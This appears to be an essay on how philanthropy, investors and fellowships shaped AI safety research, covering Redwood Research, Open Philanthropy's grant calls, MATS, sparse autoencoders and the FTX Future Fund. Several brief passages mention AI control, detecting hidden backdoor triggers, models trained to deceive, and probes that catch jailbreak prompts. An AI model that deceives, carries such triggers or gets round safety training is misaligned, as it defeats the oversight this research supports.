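Late in 2025, Nanda described a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team would stop aiming for a complete understanding of a model and instead choose tasks connected to a definite safety goal, measure progress on them and use whichever methods worked. One reason was that steering, a simple technique that adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour, had outperformed more complicated methods. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post that set out the new approach, objected that much of the safety field had stopped even trying to solve misalignment, and thought this change was another step in that direction.

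### Redwood Research tries interpretability and leaves

About three years earlier, Redwood Research had come to similar doubts. Redwood was also by far the largest philanthropic investment in a group doing this kind of work. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it in 2021, totalling $9.42 million. Good Ventures' database lists $8.79 million, perhaps because other donors paid the rest. Nick Beckstead, who also ran the 2021 call, investigated the grants. Open Philanthropy added $10.7 million over 18 months in 2022 and another $5.3 million in 2023.

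All of this $25.4 million was general support, so Redwood could choose its own topics. It spent part of the money on Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups. Its first main project was training a model never to describe injuries, and interpretability became a major focus in 2022.

In its best-known interpretability paper, Redwood studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary". The researchers identified 26 attention heads that together produce most of this behavior. Some detect that John appears twice, others keep the model from attending to John, and a last group copies the remaining name.

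An explanation of how a model works can sound convincing and still be wrong. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues pointed out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that researchers had done little work on how to tell whether an explanation is correct. Redwood Research addressed this problem in *Causal Scrubbing* by treating an explanation as a claim about which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour.

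Suppose the claim is that one attention head only detects whether a name is repeated. Its activations on any two sentences with a repeated name should then be interchangeable. The researchers make every swap that the explanation allows and run the model again. If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change.

Redwood scored each explanation by the share of the model's performance that survived the swaps. If the model's average error rises from 2 to 3 after the swaps, and uninformed guessing gives 6, the explanation accounts for three-quarters of the difference between the original model and guessing. Redwood tested the method on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and on a model that checks whether brackets are balanced.

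A strict test can show how little researchers understand. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recalled losing confidence around December 2022, while Redwood was running a training programme in interpretability. They had hoped, for example, to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", and could not. Shlegeris spent part of a week's break wondering whether the work was worth the effort. Greenblatt thought the published literature had given them an exaggerated idea of how much had already been explained, though he allowed that they might have read it carelessly.

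They also asked which safety problems required looking inside a model. Most of the candidates seemed to have an easier solution. When Redwood tried to detect hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, its complicated methods did worse than simple ones. By early 2023, Redwood was insisting on comparisons with the best simple method and looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give an advantage.

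The funder had some part in what Redwood did next, perhaps more through a question than through any condition on its grants. At a meeting in 2023, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked how Shlegeris and Greenblatt would align powerful AI if they had to do it immediately. Shlegeris had been giving talks on that question for years, but this time the discussion went further. Greenblatt worked on the question for two weeks, then for months, and the work grew into AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

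Open Philanthropy kept funding Redwood after the change, which suggests it was backing the people more than the topic. In 2026, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Redwood also trained researchers during its interpretability period. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing report with six others, later worked at Apollo and at FAR AI, another nonprofit.

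Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained worried that Anthropic was relying too heavily on interpretability. They thought some people there had treated it as likely to solve most safety problems, and that its rate of progress did not justify this. They are hardly neutral, having left the field, but other researchers, including some at Anthropic, have since found similar problems. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. The agents did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Three of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the fourth was in its fellowship programme.

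### How the 2025 call differed

By February 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for evidence that interpretability was useful. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* announced plans to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It covered 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading of model transparency:

- practical applications of methods that use a model's internals
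- monitoring activations for signs of harmful behaviour
- finding how models represent features
- small "toy" models that are easier to analyse
- training models to do more of their reasoning in readable text
- benchmarks for interpretability methods
- new model designs that are easier to understand

Two further areas concern a model's internals: estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour and explaining how training shapes internal structure. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, but only two of those eight, practical applications and the estimation of rare misbehaviour, depended mainly on looking inside a model. It set a high bar for new model designs.

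| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics | Olah, at Anthropic | Open Philanthropy, with technical advisers |
| Main aim | Translate networks into readable algorithms | Range from practical tools to new theory |
| Evidence wanted | A rigorous account of part of a model | For practical tools, a comparison with the strongest simple methods |
| Leading method of the time | Extend the Circuits work | Look beyond sparse autoencoders |

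Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the detailed guide for applicants, required anyone proposing an application of interpretability to compare it with the best "black-box" method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It gave an example in which the black-box method had performed better. Applicants looking for new ways to find features had to say which weakness of sparse autoencoders they were addressing, and small modifications of existing techniques were less likely to be funded. Open Philanthropy considered sparse autoencoders a significant breakthrough, but thought enough people were already trying to improve them.

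This was a more deliberate attempt to steer the field than the 2021 call, and it tried to move researchers away from the most popular work at the companies. Even so, the research it discouraged had come largely from those companies. The guide's references on sparse autoencoders include papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

The funder now also had its own interpretability specialist. Jake Mendel, a programme officer for technical safety, had been a research scientist at Apollo, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. The guide cites Mendel's theoretical work and suggests building on a method from Apollo that breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. Some of the alternative that Open Philanthropy offered to the companies' agenda therefore came from Apollo, which it had helped to start. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew.

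The call cannot explain why DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders, because DeepMind announced its decision in March, before applications closed. The funder and DeepMind were probably both responding to the same disappointing results. Redwood had insisted on simple comparisons two years earlier, which makes it more plausible that philanthropic funding led the criticism to develop sooner. But DeepMind could learn from its own experiments and would probably have reached the same view without Redwood.

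It is unclear how much of the $40 million went to interpretability. Open Philanthropy's call, updated after the April deadline, gives no total for the awards. One confirmed award, listed by Good Ventures, gave Redwood $1.1 million to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. The entry does not mention interpretability.

Several other grants were clearly for interpretability, but their entries do not link them to the call. Good Ventures lists $743,500 for Christopher Potts's research at Stanford. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, covering research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. Leap Labs, a start-up, received $230,000. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs* reproduces the funder's explanation that it relied mainly on an outside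 expert's advice, so much of the technical judgement came from outside the organization, as it had with Olah's text in 2021.

### Investors arrive

Investors were a third source of money. Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, develops tools for understanding and changing the internals of AI models. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors, including Anthropic. That was more than ten times the combined value of the Stanford, Geiger and Leap Labs grants and Bau's second grant, which total about $2.3 million, and more than the whole budget Open Philanthropy had planned for its 2025 call.

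Goodfire's investors expect a return, so the company needs problems that customers will pay to solve. One of its early projects examined the internals of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. This is the kind of scientific use Amodei had in mind, and it gives the company a reason to study models that safety funders might ignore. A method that works on a DNA model may also help with language models, but customers have little reason to pay for applying it there.

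In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic held a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for the meeting, describes an "awkward time" for the field, with rapid technical progress and widespread scepticism. Potts held a grant from a philanthropist, but the companies had organized the discussion of what the field should do next.

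Philanthropically funded groups helped set the agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved questions. Contributors included six researchers from Apollo, three from Anthropic, two from DeepMind, and academics such as Bau. Apollo led the paper, even though Anthropic and DeepMind had far more money and better access to models. This is better evidence of independent influence than the 2021 call, though a list of open problems does not determine which ones people work on.

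Lee Sharkey, its first author, had led interpretability at Apollo before moving to Goodfire in 2025, where he and former Apollo colleagues continued their work on breaking down a model's weights. Donors had paid for the early stages of this research, and investors then took over the funding. In 2022, people who wanted to study interpretability outside a large AI company depended mostly on universities and grants. By 2025, a venture-funded firm was hiring for the same work, so a grant to a researcher with Sharkey's record would probably have made less difference than in 2022.

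## Did funded fellowships cause the sparse autoencoder boom of 2023 and 2024?

Lee Sharkey, who later moved to Apollo and then Goodfire, helped start the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most popular line of interpretability research in 2023 and 2024. Philanthropists funded many of the people who took it up, often through MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Fellows probably did a good deal of the later work outside AI companies, including some of the research that ended the boom. But they did not invent the method, and Anthropic would almost certainly have published on it in 2023 without them.

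### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo superposition, the overlap that lets a language model store more features than it has neurons. Researchers run text through the model, save the activations from one layer as lists of numbers, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each list from a few features.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version with two steps. First, an encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths c:

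c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Each row of M is the direction of one feature, so Mx measures how closely the activations point in each direction. The offset b and the ReLU set weak matches to zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = Mᵀc

Training adjusts M and b to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by α, a number the researchers choose. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

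For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features. Feature A points along the first neuron, (1, 0), feature B along the second, (0, 1), and feature C between them, (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could mean 3 units of A plus 4 of B, or 5 units of C alone. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 7 for A and B and only 5 for C, so the penalty is lower for C. If features are rarely active, C is probably the right answer, because A and B would seldom be active together.

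The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If α is 1 and C has its true strength of 5, the loss is 5. Lowering the strength to 4.5 adds a squared error of 0.25 but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the loss falls to 4.75. Researchers later designed versions that reduce this problem.

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied small public models, one of which has 512 activations for each word or part of a word. To check whether a feature meant anything, they had GPT-4 describe it from passages that activated it. A second model used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and real activity was the feature's score. One feature for the letter W scored 0.55, while one for legal terms scored 0.19. On average, the features scored much better than single neurons in the early layers, but their advantage over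 the best older method disappeared by the fourth layer.

The reconstructions also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. They also found no obvious best value for α, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into features, a doubt that resurfaced two years later.

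### Conjecture, a group of fellows and Anthropic

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders dates from at least the 1990s, when neuroscientists used sparse coding to model the visual cortex. Researchers applied a similar method to language models in a 2021 paper, and interest revived after Anthropic's September 2022 study of superposition.

In December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, all at the private AI company Conjecture, reported a first attempt in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations by packing known features into half as many dimensions. An autoencoder recovered almost all of the features, although the researchers had thought they might need something more complicated. Results on a real language model were unclear. A very tentative estimate suggested that a tiny model held more than 100,000 features, in which case applying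 the method to the largest models might cost more than training them.

Conjecture's team found little time for the project after the first report, according to *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (April 2023). Conjecture's code was also proprietary, so outsiders had to write their own. In June 2023 a replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, released public code and mentioned that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced the result.

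Cunningham and colleagues published "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" in September 2023, with Sharkey as supervisor. They depended heavily on philanthropy, according to their acknowledgements. Hoagy Cunningham had been a MATS fellow, Logan Riggs had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Sharkey was by then at Apollo, which Open Philanthropy had helped to start. The remaining author, Aidan Ewart, was at the Bristol AI Safety Centre.

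The project needed little besides their time. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, a cloud company supplied computing through the nonprofit EleutherAI, and OpenAI provided free use of its models. Small grants to individuals can make this sort of research possible, and without such grants some of the authors would probably have needed other jobs.

Less than a month later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, with Bricken as first author. Its researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points from a one-layer language model and split the model's 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. A project of that size must have been well under way when the fellows' paper appeared, and Bricken had been working on the method since at least June. The fellows can hardly have sped up Anthropic's paper by more than a few weeks.

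Conjecture's report was more likely to have made a difference. Sharkey later estimated that it had advanced the research programme by between 0.1 and 4 months. People tend to overrate their own influence, so this modest figure is fairly convincing. Conjecture did not receive a grant for this work either. Open Philanthropy had given it $457,380 in October 2022 to host MATS in London.

### Larger models and free tools

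By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to understand the method better. That May, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. OpenAI followed in June with 16 million from GPT-4. These projects needed private models and far more computing power than a fellow could afford.

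In the summer of 2024, DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 trained autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. This made the method much cheaper for others, because a student with a laptop and rented computing could now study the features of a fairly capable model without first training an autoencoder.

Fellows supplied some of the other tools. Joseph Bloom, whom Neel Nanda of DeepMind mentored at MATS, wrote SAE Lens, a software package for training and studying autoencoders. A fellow from the summer of 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. The boom outside the companies therefore depended on both corporate and philanthropic money. DeepMind's release was probably the larger contribution, since no philanthropist was offering to train and release hundreds of autoencoders.

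Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders exceeded the evidence that they were useful. *EIS XIII*, a critique of Anthropic's May 2024 paper, accepted that the method might prove useful but objected that Anthropic had not yet shown it outperforming simpler techniques on a practical task.

### How MATS works and who paid for it

MATS began in late 2021. Its staff choose the mentors, who then choose the fellows. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a cohort of 63 fellows, selected from 429 applicants. Fellows spent ten weeks on a research project in Berkeley, with free housing and an office, and typically met their mentor at least once a week.

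They also received a stipend, which *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* advertised as $12,000. This was cheap labour by the field's standards. Apollo's annual budget for one technical employee, about $200,000, would have covered 16 fellows' stipends, though not their housing or supervision.

After the ten weeks, fellows could apply for an extension of about four months. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. Its decisions depended partly on whether fellows had won outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Both funders also supported the programme, so they helped decide who stayed.

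Open Philanthropy made four grants for MATS in 2022, worth about $5.05 million. The programme was then called SERI MATS, after a Stanford group that helped found it.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,008,127 |
| October 2022 | Conjecture, for the London programme | $457,380 |
| November 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,047,268 |
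| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 |

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, supported MATS before the program became an independent charity in 2024. AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, paid the fellows' stipends.

More money would clearly have bought more places. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, and it made room for about 18 more by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. Funders also had some influence over the research subjects, because the number of places depended partly on how much they liked that season's mentors. Drew and colleagues at MATS estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, and worried that a programme with 60 fellows might unintentionally change the field's direction.

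Nanda's stream was the largest source of interpretability fellows. He first took 30 people into a training phase with lectures, reading groups and a two-week research sprint, then kept the best 10, nearly a sixth of the whole cohort. Another 15 trained unpaid because MATS had run out of stipends. Nanda kept roughly the same design in 2025, when *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* listed about 32 places in the first phase and 8 in the second.

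Nanda worked at DeepMind throughout, so philanthropists were in effect paying junior researchers to work on questions that a company researcher had helped choose. One commenter on the retrospective thought this was a poor use of donations, since the leading companies could easily attract and pay talented people themselves. Nanda replied that company safety teams did good work and were among the best places for an interpretability researcher to learn.

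### How many of the papers came from fellows?

MATS lists 35 papers from its summer 2024 cohort of about 90 fellows, and 11 of them study or use sparse autoencoders. So do at least six other papers co-written by MATS fellows from this and other cohorts. Seventeen is a minimum, because MATS has produced more than 200 papers on all subjects since 2021.

Several of the 11 improved the method, for example by letting an autoencoder use more features on difficult words than on easy ones. Others applied it, including Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues, who found features that respond when a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, and others that respond when it does not. Changing these features could make a model refuse questions it would otherwise answer correctly, or invent facts about people it did not recognise.

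Outside the summer list, Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained autoencoders to keep the features that affect a model's output, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues nested small sets of features inside larger ones so that their autoencoders would retain general concepts as well as specific ones.

The mentors clearly influenced the 11 summer papers. Nanda or his DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote seven of them, and Sharkey co-wrote another. If MATS had not existed, these three would presumably have continued to study sparse autoencoders with less help. Most of the mentors MATS surveyed said the time they spent on fellows came out of their own projects, so the fellows' papers are not entirely a net gain.

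MATS also counts work generously. Its list for the same summer includes a METR benchmark with 23 authors, one of whom was a fellow. Some of the fellows working on autoencoders were doctoral students who might have written similar papers at their universities.

In the winter of 2023–24, about 44 percent of MATS fellows' research was on interpretability, equivalent to 28 people working for ten weeks. If the same share of the 36 extensions went to interpretability, the cohort supplied about 10 person-years, and two such cohorts a year would supply 20. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on sparse autoencoders. Not all interpretability fellows studied autoencoders, but if they had, they would have provided roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the labour while they were at MATS.

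That leaves out the fellows' later careers, which may matter more. Bloom went on to lead a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and many others found jobs in the field. The fellowships seem to have made the boom considerably larger, but most of the work would probably have happened without them.

### What fellows say they would have done otherwise

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed people from the first four programmes, which ended in the summer of 2023. Of those who answered, 78 percent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. In answer to another question, 10 percent thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months.

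The 78 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey does not separate "possibly" from "probably", and "possibly" allows for a large chance that the work would have happened anyway. Only 46 percent of alumni (72 people) replied, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. Just 68 percent of respondents had published any alignment research, most often a forum post. If the 78 percent covers only those who had published, about a quarter of all alumni are known to credit MATS in this way. The survey also came too early to cover the two 2024 cohorts, which did much of the work on autoencoders.

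Fellows' answers about their alternative plans are probably more reliable, because MATS asked for them at the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, before fellows had any work to be grateful for. Drew and colleagues report that 24 percent would have done alignment research alone, and eight of the 63 (13 percent) expected to do it with another mentor. Another 21 percent would have worked on something else at a technology company. Up to 37 percent would therefore have stayed in the field that winter, though some would have made slower progress without supervision.

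Three in ten alumni would have come without a stipend. But donors also paid for housing, an office and the company of other fellows, and alumni rated their peers and mentors as the most valuable parts of the programme. Several people met their future colleagues there. Marius Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", in a testimonial in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*.

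Hobbhahn's explanation is more persuasive than the statement itself. People who might start an organization together need to know and trust one another, and a fellowship lets them watch each other work before they commit. Open Philanthropy's start-up grant to Apollo also went to founders whom its earlier grant to MATS may have brought together, so treating the two grants as separate successes could count some of the same benefit twice.

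### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

Problems with the method appeared while it was still spreading. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, September 2024) showed that features can have unexpected gaps. For instance, a feature for words beginning with L might not activate on "lion" because a more specific feature for lions activates instead. Anyone relying on the first feature would miss such cases without knowing it. Most of the paper's authors were at LASR Labs, another AI safety research programme.

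In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that autoencoders find similarly interpretable features in trained models and in models with random weights, which have learned nothing. This raised doubts about how researchers had been judging success, because being able to describe a feature neatly is weak evidence that the model uses it in its computation.

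MATS fellows produced several of the other criticisms. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues decomposed the features of a large autoencoder by training a second autoencoder on them. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that small autoencoders miss information that larger ones capture. These results made it unlikely that the method was discovering a model's basic units, which many researchers had hoped it would do. Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Conmy tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model by suppressing the relevant features. This worked for some questions, but suppressing several features at once had side effects as bad as or worse than those of an existing method.

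Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained classifiers to detect concepts from a model's activations, and chose conditions in which good features should help, such as very little data or many wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on a single data set, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admitted that "we really wanted SAEs to win" and described several promising findings that disappeared when they compared autoencoders with a strong enough simple method. Joshua Engels was a MATS fellow, and Nanda was a co-author.

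Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind then ran their own test, training classifiers to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained the classifiers on some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on others. They hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful features would handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, since it had less opportunity to learn irrelevant details.

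A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect even on new jailbreaks. A classifier using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders were useful in one way, showing that harmful and harmless examples in the data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The researchers corrected this, which made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because a probe trained on the uncorrected data might have relied on the brackets.

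Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified a change of direction. Three negative results from outside the team also influenced them, and MATS fellows had co-authored two of these. They concluded that the field was probably "over invested" in the method, including their own team, which had worked mainly on autoencoders a year earlier. They turned to other subjects, including models that researchers deliberately train to deceive.

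Results on SAEBench, a public set of tests that MATS fellows helped to create, supported the change. Autoencoders with better reconstruction and sparsity were not reliably better at practical tasks, though much of the work during the boom had gone into improving those two measures. The nested design by Bussmann and colleagues made substantial progress on the gaps that Chanin had described, so at least some of the faults were repairable.

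Researchers still use sparse autoencoders in 2026, as one tool among several. Smith and colleagues still recommended them for exploring why a model behaves strangely when a researcher does not yet know what to look for and so cannot train a probe. Researchers also continue to work on the autoencoders themselves. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data with known features, an approach Conjecture also took in 2022, because existing tests were too noisy to tell good designs apart. Fewer researchers now expect the method to produce a complete list of a model's features, or a guarantee of safety based on one.

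### Did funders or researchers move first?

Open Philanthropy's first 2022 grant for MATS came five months before Anthropic's paper on superposition and eight months before Conjecture's report, so it cannot have been a response to sparse autoencoders. Open Philanthropy was paying to train people, not to start work on sparse autoencoders, and mentors and fellows chose the most exciting subject available. Olah's invitation in the 2021 call to find ways of unfolding superposition was the closest thing to a request for such work.

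The fellows would probably have studied something else if Conjecture and Anthropic had not done their work. Without the fellowships, the companies would still have published their main results, but fewer outsiders would have extended and tested them. Criticism of sparse autoencoders might have suffered most. DeepMind could run its own experiments, but a company has less reason than outsiders to publish a careful account of why its favourite method fails, and outside teams had already done some of the critical research.

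Researchers also led the move away from sparse autoencoders. In May 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44 to 35 percent of its fellows' research, but it attributed this to its available mentors and research priorities rather than to doubts about autoencoders. Open Philanthropy's February 2025 call for proposals, which discouraged small modifications of the method, came about a month before DeepMind's announcement, but by then researchers had been publishing criticisms for most of a year.

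Funders and researchers are not always different people, however. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues thanked Jake Mendel for help designing their experiments. Two years later, Mendel was helping Open Philanthropy decide which interpretability research to fund.

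## What happened to AI safety research when the FTX Future Fund collapsed?

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is useful evidence of how much AI safety research depended on philanthropy, because the money disappeared suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The fund opened in February 2022, soon became one of the largest supporters of AI safety, and closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. A jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder, of fraud.

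The two best-documented AI safety groups with FTX grants both survived, probably because Open Philanthropy replaced much of the money. The larger loss to the field seems to have been the grants that the Future Fund would have made later. That loss is hard to measure because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and interest in AI safety then grew quickly.

### What the Future Fund paid for

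The Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). Besides AI, it supported pandemic prevention and effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million, or 15 percent of the total.

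The fund was also testing ways to give money away quickly. It chose more than 100 regrantors, gave each a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually took no more than 72 hours to review a grant they recommended. A three-week open call attracted over 1,700 applications. Staff found some projects themselves.

| How the fund found the project | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
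| Open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Staff search | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |

These figures include investments, and the amounts are rounded. More than half of the AI money went through regrantors, compared with less than a quarter of the money overall. This made the fund's AI grants more likely than its other grants to support work that nobody else would have paid for. Regrantors were supposed to find projects that the fund's staff would never have heard of. The staff had expected that the best projects it found itself would have been paid for by other donors, and by June its experience seemed to confirm this.

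By September the staff had committed over $160 million and the regrantors over $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Fortune's total of $160 million for the same date seems to leave out the regrantors. If AI still received 15 percent of the combined $210 million, it would have been promised about $32 million, which matches the August estimate from the fund's archived grant list. Some grantees may never have received all they were promised.

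The New York Times published a much larger figure of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic. FTX received shares in return, which the bankrupt company could sell to recover money, and Anthropic did not have to look for another donor. Without the investment, the total is about $30 million, close to the other estimate.

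Little of that money clearly went to evaluations or interpretability. The fund's AI grants included $5 million to Ought for Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. It also gave $490,000 to a training programme, $250,000 for a survey of when AI might outperform people, and $30,000 for prizes in adversarial robustness. The most relevant grantees are the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as an evaluations team, and the Center for AI Safety.

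### Two groups that found replacement money

ARC had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation earlier in 2022. After the bankruptcy, it decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. ARC promised in *Funding from FTX* (2022) to set the full amount aside until it could return it. The decision was easy for ARC because it still had most of the money and other supporters were happy to replace the funding. In 2024, ARC paid the money to FTX's bankruptcy estate, after deducting legal and administrative costs.

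In November 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded ARC exactly $1.25 million over two years. The identical sum, the timing and ARC's own statement make it very likely that this grant replaced FTX money. This isn't certain, because Open Philanthropy did not mention FTX in its notice, and it had already given ARC a smaller grant in March and might have planned a larger one anyway.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also gave ARC $2.179 million for general support in 2022, more than FTX had given. So the evaluations team probably would not have been in much danger of closing even if Open Philanthropy had refused to help.

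The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and tries to bring new people into the field, had more to lose. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a general-support grant of $5.16 million that November, equal to about four-fifths of the FTX amount.

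The case for backfilling is weaker here than at ARC. The amounts differ, and Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the size of its grant. Its database lists only the month of each award, so Open Philanthropy could have decided in the first days of November, before FTX failed. It also made two grants for the MATS fellowship that month, totaling about $3.6 million, which shows that a November date alone is not evidence that a grant was meant to replace FTX money. Still, a group that had just lost its prospects of further FTX money, and might have to return what it had, would have been an obvious candidate for replacement funding.

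Open Philanthropy gave the center another $4.03 million in 2023. That October, Open Philanthropy made a $1.87 million exit grant, a final payment meant to give a group time to find other donors. If Open Philanthropy did take over FTX's role, it did so for only about a year.

Meanwhile, FTX's new managers were trying to trace the payments. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports that the center had received them between May and September 2022. According to FTX's court filing, the center refused to explain the transfers voluntarily. After a phone call and several emails did not settle the matter, FTX asked the court for a subpoena in October 2023.

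The center kept working throughout, and in May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI researchers and company executives, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Longterm Wiki lists the statement among the work Open Philanthropy's money supported. Without a replacement for the FTX money, the center might well have spent those months cutting staff.

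### Who went without

Soon after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had not received all the money they were promised, or who wanted to return what they had received. Its *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* was explicitly for requests "to fill the resulting funding gap", and applicants with new projects had to go elsewhere.

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy promised to take the benefits of stability into account but otherwise to judge requests from these grantees like any others, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. Five months later, a reader asked how many grants the programme had made and received no public answer there. Berger lists the programme among Open Philanthropy's highlights of the year in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans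 For 2023* but gives no total either.

Nobody seems to have published a list of the AI safety projects that closed, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. Grants databases record successful rescues, but a researcher whose grant never arrived may have taken another job without leaving any record. People seem to have expected such losses. Nonlinear, a small AI safety organization, announced emergency funding two days after the bankruptcy, and a job-matching service for affected grantees appeared eight days later.

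Some losses are clear even without such a list. More than 100 regrantors could no longer fund projects they had found. The Future Fund had also been running an essay contest on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy launched a smaller one in 2023, with prizes of up to $50,000.

Grantees with multi-year awards could lose the later payments. The best-documented example is outside AI. The news organization ProPublica had received part of a grant from Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried foundation, and expected further payments in April 2023 and April 2024. Fortune reported that the foundation had put both on hold. ProPublica told its staff that it would use other resources to continue the work, but a new research group with one main donor would rarely have had that option.

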